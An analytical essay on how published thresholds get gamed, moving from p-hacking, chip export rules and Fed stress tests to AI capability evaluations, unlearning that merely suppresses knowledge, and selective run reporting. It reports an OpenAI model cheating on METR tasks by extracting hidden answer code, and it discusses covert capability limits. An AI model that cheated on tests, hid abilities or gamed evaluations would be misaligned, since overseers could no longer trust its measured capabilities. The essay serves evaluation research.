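Many researchers rely on pre-registration to prevent p-hacking. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) tested whether this works by comparing pre-registered randomised trials with unregistered ones, using 15,992 test statistics from 15 leading economics journals.

Registration by itself made no meaningful difference to the pattern of results. Many registrations had no analysis plan, or one too vague to restrict how researchers analyzed their data. Brodeur and colleagues found significantly less p-hacking in studies with a complete plan. They compared published studies, so some of the difference may exist because careful researchers write complete plans and would have avoided p-hacking without one.

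In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before the researcher has any results, which removes most of the reward for getting a significant one. Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021). The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Some of the gap may come from researchers using registered reports for riskier hypotheses, but 96% is too high to be a believable success rate for honest guesses about human behaviour.

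This is probably the most useful result in the section for AI developers. A framework that announces a cut-off but leaves the elicitation effort, choice of tasks and method of combining scores until later is like a registration with no analysis plan. The economics evidence gives little reason to expect such a cut-off to restrain anyone. By the same evidence, the virus trial of Claude Opus 4.5 looks better than most, because Anthropic had fixed both the measures and the numbers that would count as a signal.

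### Chips built to a specification

On 7 October 2022, the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence only if it reached two published thresholds. The first was a processing power score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

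Nvidia's A100, then its standard AI chip, performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. This gave it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, which was 4% above the cut-off. Its links to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly at the cut-off for connection speed. Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue from China, so it had a strong financial incentive to design a version that fell below one of the cut-offs.

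That version, the A800, became public about a month after the rule. Nvidia slowed the links to 400 gigabytes per second and left the processing power unchanged. The company said the chip met the government's export test and that customers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. In 2023 it did the same with its newer H100 and called the result the H800.

| Chip | Processing score (2022 line: 4,800) | Links, gigabytes per second (2022 line: 600) | Licence needed under the 2022 rule |
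|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No |

The H800 was legal to export even though it scored more than three times the processing threshold. Slower links matter because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the rule had some effect, but not much. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and wrote software to make better use of the slower links.

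The Department of Commerce revised the rule on 17 October 2023, just over a year after the original. It dropped the test of link speed, so any chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more needed a licence. To stop companies from getting round the limit with many small chips, it also added a measure of "performance density", the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score of 1,600 or more now needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. For chips in a band below these thresholds, exporters had to notify the department of a sale and wait to see whether it objected. The A800 and H800 both needed licences under the revised rule.

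Nvidia also designed a chip to fit the new limits. The intermediate band began at a processing score of 2,400 if the density was at least 1.6, or at a score of 1,600 if the density was at least 3.2. Nvidia's H20 had a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so its score was 1.3% too low for the first cut-off and its density was too low for the second. The rule set no limit on memory speed, and the H20 had faster memory than the H100, which helps when running a finished model.

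Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI work, she would control the new chip "the very next day". The government did not require export licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had redesigned in this way, until April 2025, and about three months later it said it would grant them.

The department had good reason to publish its numbers, because an exporter has to know which goods it may ship. Under a vague rule, Nvidia would have had to ask about each chip, and the department's answers would have revealed the same information one chip at a time. The published figures also let anyone compare the A800's specifications with the rule and find the property that Nvidia had changed. The department's mistake in 2022 was to exempt a chip that fell below the cut-off on either property, so a company needed to weaken only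 whichever was easier to give up.

### The bank test the Federal Reserve kept secret

The Federal Reserve took the opposite approach with its stress tests. Since the 2008 financial crisis, it has estimated each year how much capital the largest US banks would lose in an imaginary severe recession. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to.

The Fed's stress test result helps set how much capital a bank must hold. The Fed takes the bank's starting capital, as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, subtracts the lowest level it reaches in the test, and adds a year of planned dividends. This "stress capital buffer" is never less than 2.5%. If a bank's capital falls from 12.5% to 9.5% in the test and its planned dividends come to 0.5%, it must hold a buffer of 3.5% on top of the ordinary minimum. A bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted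 assets needs $500 million less capital for every tenth of a percentage point it takes off its buffer.

For years, the Federal Reserve described its stress-test scenarios but not the full models it used to estimate losses under them. According to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), it gave only a broad description of the models until 2018. From 2019 it explained certain equations and key variables and showed how the models would treat hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still did not release the complete models.

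The Federal Reserve kept its full stress-test models secret because it feared that banks would buy assets whose risks the models understated, lowering their estimated losses without becoming safer. It also worried that banks would copy its models and neglect their own, so that they would all share any mistake in the Fed's. Guynn, in a 2019 paper for the Boston Fed, objected that this secrecy would eventually undermine the Fed's political legitimacy. He accepted secrecy only where it prevented a specific, serious and immediate public harm, such as a financial panic, or encouraged banks to share confidential information.

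#### Gaming on one side, timidity on the other

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) examines whether a regulator should reveal its stress-test model to banks. In its theory, a bank that knows the model games the test, while a bank that doesn't may avoid investments that would benefit society because it fears failing.

Suppose a bank could earn 4 by lending to small businesses and would lose 20 by failing the test. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that these loans would make it fail under the secret model, its expected loss is 6. That is more than it would earn, so it doesn't lend, even though the loans may be sound. If the regulator made the test easier and this cut the chance of failure to 10%, the expected loss would fall to 2 and the bank would lend. But an easier test would also pass some banks that ought to fail.

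Leitner and Williams show that a regulator can solve the problem of timid banks in this way and may still do better by disclosing something, for example if capital shortfalls aren't very costly. Within a restricted class of simple disclosure policies, the best one reveals information on one side of a cut-off and withholds it on the other. In this theory, neither secrecy nor openness is always better. But a hidden rule can deter firms from doing things the regulator wants them to do, an effect that the simple cost model leaves out.

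#### The Fed publishes

In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would overhaul its stress tests, and trade groups representing the large banks sued it the same month for more transparency and a say in the tests' design. On 24 October 2025 the Fed issued two proposals. The first invited comment on the stress-test models and on a process for consulting the public about the annual scenarios and any material changes to the models (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). The second set out the 2026 scenarios. The staff memo *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Federal Reserve, 2025) recommended publishing the models for comment. The accompanying documents gave the models' equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations.

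Michael Barr, a member of the Fed's board and formerly its head of supervision, cast the only vote against the proposals. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted "overly optimistic projections", partly from less cautious models and partly from gaming by banks. He also warned that the test could become "ossified". Once the Fed has to consult the public before changing a model, it takes longer to correct the model's weaknesses, and banks have longer to adapt to them.

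In February 2026 the Fed settled that year's stress test scenarios but left banks' existing buffers in place until 2027, because it wanted to calculate new ones only with models that took public comments into account (Federal Reserve, 2026). *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the board voted 6–1 on 30 September 2026 to make the reforms final. The Fed will now seek comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models.

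From 2028 the Fed will also base a bank's capital buffer on the average of its two latest stress-test results. The Fed expects the whole package to cut year-to-year swings in capital requirements by about 50% without materially changing the total, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* (2026). Averaging alone could produce that cut. Consecutive two-year averages share a year, so they differ by half the gap between the two results they don't share. If results vary independently from year to year, that gap is typically as large as the change between one year's result and the next, so averaging halves the swings.

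Each year, the Fed will test banks with large trading businesses against two hypothetical market shocks and count the larger loss. A bank therefore gains little by arranging its portfolio to do well in one shock if it does badly in the other. This provides a modest defence against gaming, even though the models are public.

Barr also voted against the final rules, arguing that they would weaken the test and leave it without credibility. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍, 2026) reports that Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, considers the test increasingly hollow. He thinks the Fed should stop using it to set capital requirements and instead use it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses. *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* (Hill, 2026) reports that the banks' trade groups dropped their lawsuit after the Fed approved the final rules.

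Nobody yet knows whether Barr is right about gaming. The first buffers to use the published and revised models are due in 2027, and banks need time to rearrange their portfolios. The 2026 results are hardly evidence either way, because all the large banks passed and large banks had also passed under the secret models.

### How closely AI evaluations resemble these cases

Published cut-offs were easier to exploit when the consequences changed sharply at the threshold, when firms could cheaply adjust what was measured, and when firms ran the tests themselves.

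| Case | What changed at the line | How firms could get across | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fuel economy | $1,000 of tax for a tenth of a mile per gallon | Small changes to the car | Mostly the carmaker, with some government checks |
| Japanese weight classes | A target 8% easier for one kilogram | Extra weight | The carmaker, though anyone can weigh a car |
| Diesel emissions | Permission to sell the car | Software | Mostly the carmaker, with some government checks |
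| Research results | Publication or drug approval | A choice of analysis after seeing the data | The researcher or sponsor |
| Chip exports | Freedom to sell without a licence | Slower links or less processing power | The manufacturer, with specifications that others can check |
| Bank stress tests | Pass or fail until 2020, now mostly a sliding scale | A different mix of assets | The Federal Reserve |

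AI evaluations have all three features, although how sharp the step is depends on how expensive the safeguards are. Developers usually run the tests themselves, and they can lower a score without changing the model by putting less effort into elicitation. AI evaluations therefore resemble p-values and diesel emissions more than chip exports, where Nvidia had to build a different product and customers could measure what they had bought.

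Outsiders will find it harder to detect gaming from AI test scores alone. Brodeur and colleagues could study thousands of test statistics, and Ito and Sallee could study an entire car market. Only a handful of companies release leading AI models, each releases a few a year, and the tests keep changing. If honest scores close to a cut-off are equally likely to fall on either side, four close results would all fall below it by chance one time in 16. Five would all fall below it one time in 32, which is enough to meet the conventional 0.05 significance level, but the five would have to come from comparable tests.

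An outside tester who can use only the public version of an AI model also has no equivalent of a road test, because the model's refusals can hide a dangerous ability. The West Virginia researchers could buy the same Volkswagen as anyone else, drive it on a real road, and measure the harmful gas directly with a sensor in the exhaust.

Carmakers and banks also face rules that someone else wrote. Volkswagen could not raise the nitrogen oxide limit to suit its engines, so it had to cheat or build a cleaner car. An AI developer with a voluntary framework can rewrite the threshold or reinterpret the result, which may be easier than manipulating a test. The bunching in these other fields could therefore overstate how much score-lowering to expect from developers that control their own rules. Score-lowering may become more common if legislators take that control away.

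Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised the emissions test, because the cars had no stake in passing it and could not have detected it on their own.

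## Can developers train towards a result below the line?

Suppose a developer trains a model until its score on a biology test falls from 60 to 40, below the cut-off of 50. The developer can't tell from the score alone which of three things happened. The model may have lost the dangerous ability. It may still have the ability in a form that a little more training would bring back. Or it may still have the full ability and do worse only on that test.

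Training a model to score below the line should exempt its developer from safeguards only if the training removes the dangerous ability. Developers owe no safeguards below the line because a thief who copies the model should get nothing dangerous, and a customer who gets round its refusals should find no weapons knowledge. If the developer has only suppressed the ability, a thief can retrain the model to recover it, and the exemption has left a dangerous model unprotected.

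### Leaving the knowledge out

The most direct way to keep a model from learning something is to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

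They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless biology used as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general subjects did not drop noticeably.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text on the subject. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as safeguards added after a model's initial training. The team also trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly undid "circuit breaking", a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful subjects, but didn't change the filtered models' biology scores.

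The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, and did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no defence withstood retraining combined with supplied passages. An evaluator who tests a filtered model without a search tool could therefore underestimate what a user can do with both, although that user could also look up the information without the model.

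O'Brien and colleagues used small models and trained them only until the unfiltered version got half the questions right. The experiment shows that a developer can lower a score by leaving knowledge out of the training data, but it's weak evidence about how long the lower score would last in a leading model.

### Hiding it instead

A developer has to decide on filtering before training. If it discovers a high score afterwards, it would have to retrain the model from scratch to filter, so it has a strong reason to try "unlearning", which adjusts a finished model to remove particular knowledge.

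*Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "unlearning", says the adjusted model should be approximately equivalent to one trained without the material. If the material also contributed to useful abilities, the model has to lose those too. A method that keeps them may be useful, but it counts as suppression or editing. In the cost model, suppression is therefore the cheaper way to lower a score, because the developer keeps more of what it can sell.

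Most unlearning methods fall short of the standard. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) says that common safety training hides dangerous knowledge with minimal changes to the model, and that specialised unlearning is also easy to reverse. According to *Erase or Hide?* (2025), existing methods often create neurons that suppress the display of knowledge but leave the knowledge intact. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that traces of knowledge survived erasure and could re-emerge by accident when researchers trained a model on unrelated material.

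Evaluators can look for suppression by training the model again. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), the researchers erased 18 concepts from a small language model, then trained it on paragraphs about each concept that left out direct answers to the test questions. If the model's answers improve anyway, it is presumably drawing on knowledge it already had. With both erasure methods they tracked, the recovery levelled off within two passes through the paragraphs.

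### How fast is suspiciously fast?

A model can also be quick to learn something it was never taught, which is a problem for this test. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models without letting them learn from the moves players make when in check. One of these models often ignored the check. But among legal replies, its top choice matched the move played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a normally trained model and 30% by chance. The model had learned most of the judgement needed from the rest of the game.

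When Marosi and Antal restored the missing lessons, the most advanced models needed less than 1% of the data that a model starting from scratch would need, or 3.1 to 7.5% counting some preparatory steps that contained none of the restored material. To check that the models weren't fast learners in general, the researchers also taught them a scrambled rule of equal difficulty. The scrambled rule took 2.4 to 16 times as much data.

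An evaluator who sees a score recover after a little training cannot conclude that the developer hid the ability. The evaluator needs a comparison, ideally with a similar model that had not previously been trained on the material.

| What the evaluator does | If the ability is gone | If the ability is suppressed | If only the score has moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks in another format, or removes refusals and blocks | Score stays low | Score usually stays low | Score recovers |
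| Trains the model on unrelated text | Score stays low | Score may recover | No training needed |
| Trains the model on the subject | Score rises about as fast as for a model that never saw the material | Score rises faster than that | No training needed |

The comparison model is the main expense. A developer can train one at small scale, but training a second leading model just to check the first would roughly double the training cost.

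Marosi and Antal also found that a withheld skill takes less data to restore as the model improves at everything else. In chess and web text, the data needed fell about tenfold for each logit by which a normally trained model at the same stage exceeded the target. A logit is a unit of log-odds, and an increase of one logit raises a probability from 50% to 73%. If the target is 50%, restoring the skill at a stage where a normal model reaches 73% therefore takes about a tenth of the data it would have taken when a normal model was at 50%. For strings describing molecules, the data needed fell only fourfold per logit.

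Another filtering experiment makes the *Deep Ignorance* result look less permanent. Marosi and Antal report that Rathi and Radford, who filtered medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, could restore the lost performance with less than 0.2% of the original number of training tokens. O'Brien and colleagues trained their *Deep Ignorance* models on 550 billion tokens, so the same share would be less than 1.1 billion. Their attack used only 305 million, or 0.055%, and the models might have regained the lost performance with three or four times as much text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred training steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to get, since building the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000.

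Whether a model has lost an ability depends partly on how much effort it would take to restore it. A developer claiming that its model lacks an ability could report that effort alongside the model's score, and measure it again for each new model.

### Two developers lower or test an ability

OpenAI ran a retraining test of this sort before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Outsiders can retrain this model because OpenAI published its weights, the parameters set during training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using web browsing for the biology tasks and hacking contests for the cybersecurity ones. The retrained model still did worse than o3, another OpenAI model, which was itself below the High level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b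 & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded from this evidence that the larger version had not reached High in either field.

That is a much better basis for an inability argument than a low score on the model as released, but it still depends on how hard OpenAI itself tried.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, ITPro reported. Anthropic was holding back a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and wanted to try out new cyber safeguards on a weaker one first. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged Opus 4.7's cyber ability similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The training may have cancelled out an improvement that would otherwise have come with a better model, or it may have had little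 effect.

Nothing here suggests that Anthropic was aiming at a cut-off, but a developer that was could truthfully describe its training in the same words.

### When only the number moves

A model's score on a multiple-choice test can misrepresent what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options. A model that had relied on this shortcut and then stopped using it could drop 21 points without losing any knowledge of biology. To address this, the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added the format in which the model sees no options.

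A developer can also put safeguards between the model and the person testing it. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two forms of one model with the same weights. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards. If Fable 5 detected a request about cybersecurity or biology, it visibly handed the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. For requests about building leading AI models, the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), said the limits would "not be visible to the user" and would work by altering the prompt or the model's internal processing. Anthropic estimated that these limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

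Researchers were furious. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics expected a tool either to do what they asked or to tell them that it wouldn't. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that AI researchers would never know whether the model had held back on their request, so they couldn't report the filter's mistakes. It also noted that Anthropic's launch post had listed the visible safeguards but not this one.

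The essay suggests that the secrecy may have been meant to hinder people who try to break safeguards. They often work by trial and error, and they can see from a visible block that an attempt has failed. If that was the reason, though, it is odd that Anthropic used visible blocks for biology and cybersecurity, where a successful attack could do more harm.

Anthropic apologized within about a day and made the restriction visible, but kept it in place. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. The company warned that users might see more harmless requests blocked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, says that these requests also fall back to an Opus model or return a refusal with a reason.

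Visible blocks still complicate testing. In *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, DeepLearning.AI reports that Vals AI, an independent testing company, scored Fable 5 at 93.18% on graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked ones. Counting blocked questions as failures cut the score to 55.56%. Neither score measures Fable 5 on its own, but Vals AI could see which questions the safeguards had affected and publish both scores. If the limits had been hidden, it would have had only one score and could not have separated out the affected questions.

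This was not threshold gaming, because Anthropic did not use the restricted model to claim a result below a threshold. Its dangerous-capability tests used Mythos 5, including an earlier version without the usual refusals. Anthropic treated the model as able to help people with basic training make known weapons and applied the safeguards for that level. Its system card also warns that a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to the unrestricted biology abilities, for instance by stealing the weights, in which case blocks on the public version would not help.

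### OpenAI's proposal to measure the whole model

Targeted training can move a score on one danger while leaving most of the model alone. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers track something more general and agree on limits tied to it. The measure is log-perplexity, which describes how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before. For a text of N tokens,

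log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, based on the tokens before it. If a model gives the right token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 in a three-token text, the logarithms add up to −2.30 and the log-perplexity is 0.77. Lower is better. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity itself, here about 2.15, which means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens.

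OpenAI published values measured on its internal code. The table converts them into the probability a model typically gives the right token (a geometric mean), assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
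| Recent models | Below 0.8 | 45% or more | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.7 | 50 to 51% | Further abilities that nobody can yet name |

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, also reported a result, 0.819 for a model called MAI-2 Base, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the same test text, and both companies divide text into tokens the same way, so their numbers are directly comparable. Suleyman noted that other developers split text differently and might have to report a different unit, bits per byte.

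Pachocki wants developers to agree not to pass a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. PYMNTS notes that he set no date. He also did not say what the limit should be, so his proposal does not yet give anyone a line to train towards.

He lists four weaknesses himself. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It misses progress made after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. And nobody knows the lowest achievable value, so progress will appear to slow near that floor even if small gains there bring large jumps in ability. Mowshowitz adds that tokenizers and training methods also change the score, and developers can game a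 measure that depends on so many of their own choices.

The most serious omission for a limit seems to be later training. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI taught its models to reason at length before answering, which made them far more capable without improving their perplexity. A developer that stopped pretraining at an agreed limit would have a weaker base model, which is the sort of reduction a threshold should encourage. But it could then use the computing power it saved for reasoning, much as Nvidia weakened only the property that the export rule measured.

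Marosi and Antal's experiments do support watching prediction error in some form. They used it to measure a model's general progress, and found that withheld skills became easier to restore as the error fell. A perplexity figure could therefore help a developer decide how soon to retest a filtered model.

### Lines drawn in computing power

Some laws already use a general measure, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's frontier AI law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶.

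A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations could stop 6% early and finish just under California's line with a slightly weaker model. A developer that found a way to train twice as efficiently could build the same model with half the operations. For this reason, a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, prefers perplexity to computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration appears to come from using computing power more efficiently.

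It is unclear whether developers have deliberately kept training runs just under either line. A study looking for runs clustered there would need accurate compute figures for many runs, but developers of leading models seldom publish them, so outsiders have to estimate. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a run of 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations could be estimated at anywhere from 0.45 to 1.8 × 10²⁶. Errors that large would hide a cluster just below the line, and outsiders could not tell whether a run that fell a few per cent short did so deliberately.

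## Can testing and reporting choices move a result below the line?

A developer can also lower its model's score by changing the test instead of the model. Suppose a rule requires safeguards if the model solves at least 50 of 100 tasks. Even with a rule that looks this exact, someone has to decide which version of the model to test, how hard to try, what counts as solving a task, which runs to include, and whether the score settles the matter. Any of these decisions can put the same model on either side of the line. In the cost model, v is close to zero for all of them, because customers still get the same product.

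### Setting up the test

Developers save copies of a model as they train it, and a copy from some months before release will usually score lower than the finished model, so a rule has to specify when to test. Under version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, Anthropic had to run a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or once six months' worth of better elicitation methods had accumulated. It measured the rise from the last model it had fully assessed, so two threefold rises in a row would count as a ninefold rise and require the test. But a model with 3.9 times the effective compute of the last one assessed, five months later, needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it. Anthropic called the measurement of effective compute "an open research question", so someone who calculated a 3.9-fold rise could probably have justified a figure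 of 4.1 too.

If a model's result was "just barely below the threshold", the officer could also reduce the amount of training allowed before safeguards were in place. This is a sensible response, but the officer did not have to take it.

For elicitation, Anthropic's researchers had to show that they could not get seriously useful results from the model with a realistic attacker's resources. They had to assume that attackers might steal the model or get round its refusals. At a minimum, they had to train it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. Beyond that minimum, somebody has to judge what resources a realistic attacker would have.

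The number of attempts alone can decide the result. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on each attempt. With one attempt per task, it scores about 30%. If the testers allow two attempts and count a task as solved when either works, it scores 1 − 0.7², or 51%, and with four attempts it scores 76%. The fairest figure depends on the danger. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't, while a novice with four different laboratory plans may be unable to tell which one is right.

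The way testers count refusals can also change a score. If a model refuses 10 of the 100 tasks and solves 47 of the rest, it scores 47% when refusals count as failures and 52% when testers leave them out. Vals AI had a similar problem with Claude Fable 5, whose two scores were almost 38 points apart. Anthropic's 2025 policy mostly removed this choice by requiring tests on versions without the safety training that produces refusals, although those versions may still refuse occasionally.

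### When the model cheats

Models sometimes pass a test by breaking its rules, and the testers then have to decide how to count the pass. In June 2026, METR (2026) published results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR was estimating the model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

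METR says a model is cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. Its estimate for Sol depends heavily on how it scores those attempts.

| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
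|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given, as the estimate is far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Switching from failure to success multiplies the estimate by about 24. Sampling error is smaller, though still large. The top of the interval for METR's usual method is eight times the bottom. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes, a factor of less than five. If a rule had set the line at 40 hours, a working week, Sol would have been below it by METR's usual method and above it by either of the others.

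Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to estimate how much work a model can do honestly. But Sol might have solved some of those tasks properly if it had found no way to cheat. If so, counting them as failures understates its ability, and a test meant to rule out danger should avoid that error. Leaving the attempts out avoids that problem, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and the top of the interval rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success surely overstates Sol's ability as a programmer. It may be more accurate as evidence about hacking, because finding a hole in a supposedly sealed test is itself a small piece of hacking.

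METR also thinks that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a tester could shift the result before scoring any attempts.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-run trend in AI progress. The inference is reasonable, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it, and some of the evidence came from OpenAI, which had an interest in the result.

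METR already had a usual method and published the alternatives beside it. A developer reporting on its own model could have published 11.3 hours alone without saying anything false. As Transformer points out, that figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, so few readers would have had reason to look closer. METR's report also needed approval from OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff. METR changed no conclusions after their review, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

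### Choosing among runs

A result can also fall below the line by chance. Suppose a model's true success rate on a certain kind of task is 52%, and the line is 50%. If each run draws 100 such tasks, the standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 100), or about five percentage points, and the model solves fewer than 50 tasks about 31% of the time.

Suppose the developer makes four independent runs and reports the lowest. The reported score falls below the line unless all four runs score 50 or more, so the chance of a score below the line is 1 − 0.69⁴, or about 77%. The lowest of four runs averages about 47%, five points under the true score. If the developer instead pools the runs into one test of 400 tasks, the chance drops to about 20%.

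A stricter rule would require the developer to show that the model is below the line even after allowing for bad luck. The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence range would have to be below 50%, so the model could solve at most 41 of 100 tasks.

| What the developer reports | Chance that the score is below 50% | Chance that the upper 95% bound is below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 31% | 2% |
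| The lowest of four runs | 77% | 7% |
| Four runs pooled | 20% | Under 1% |

The strict rule doesn't stop a developer from picking its lowest run, but it makes picking far less rewarding. It also changes the size of test that benefits the developer. Under the plain cut-off, a developer whose model is slightly over the line benefits from a small, noisy test. On only 25 tasks, the 52% model would score below half about 42% of the time. A developer whose model really is below the line benefits from a large test under the confidence bound, because a model that truly succeeds on 45% of tasks would meet the strict rule only about 24% of the time on 100 tasks, but about 93% of the time on 1,000. As a result, developers either pay for bigger tests, which are hard to produce when experts have to write and check every question, or put safeguards on some models that didn't need them.

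A developer can end up reporting its lowest run without cheating. It might rerun a test only when the result is unwelcome, and find a real fault each time, such as a crashed server, a badly worded prompt or a broken tool. Runs with welcome results have faults too, but the developer doesn't look for them. With the 52% model, such a developer would need a little over three runs on average to get a score below the line.

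These figures assume that every run uses fresh tasks. If all four runs use the same 100 tasks, the scores will vary less. In the extreme case, the model solves the same 52 tasks every time, so every run scores 52% and choosing which run to report makes no difference. The developer could still benefit from its choice of tasks.

### From scores to a decision

Most thresholds involve more than one test, so someone also has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose three independent tests each put the 52% model above the line 69% of the time. The model crosses the threshold 97% of the time if exceeding the line on any one test is enough, but only 33% of the time if it has to exceed the line on all three.

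The burden of proof matters even more. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold or else act as though the model had crossed it. The strict rule in the example works the same way. About 98% of the time, the developer of the 52% model cannot prove that the model is below the line, so the model gets its safeguards. If somebody instead had to prove with the same confidence that the same model was above the line, using the same test and cut-off, the model would have to solve at least 59 tasks out of 100, which happens about 10% of the time.

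Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, leaves more to judgement. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated research as met "if we determine" that either of two conditions holds. One is that the rate of AI progress has doubled. Anthropic compares progress with what it would otherwise expect and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without significant help from AI. In its example, models normally improve ninefold in a year, counting both extra computing power and better methods. Doubling that rate means two years' progress in one, so the condition would be met by an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a year.

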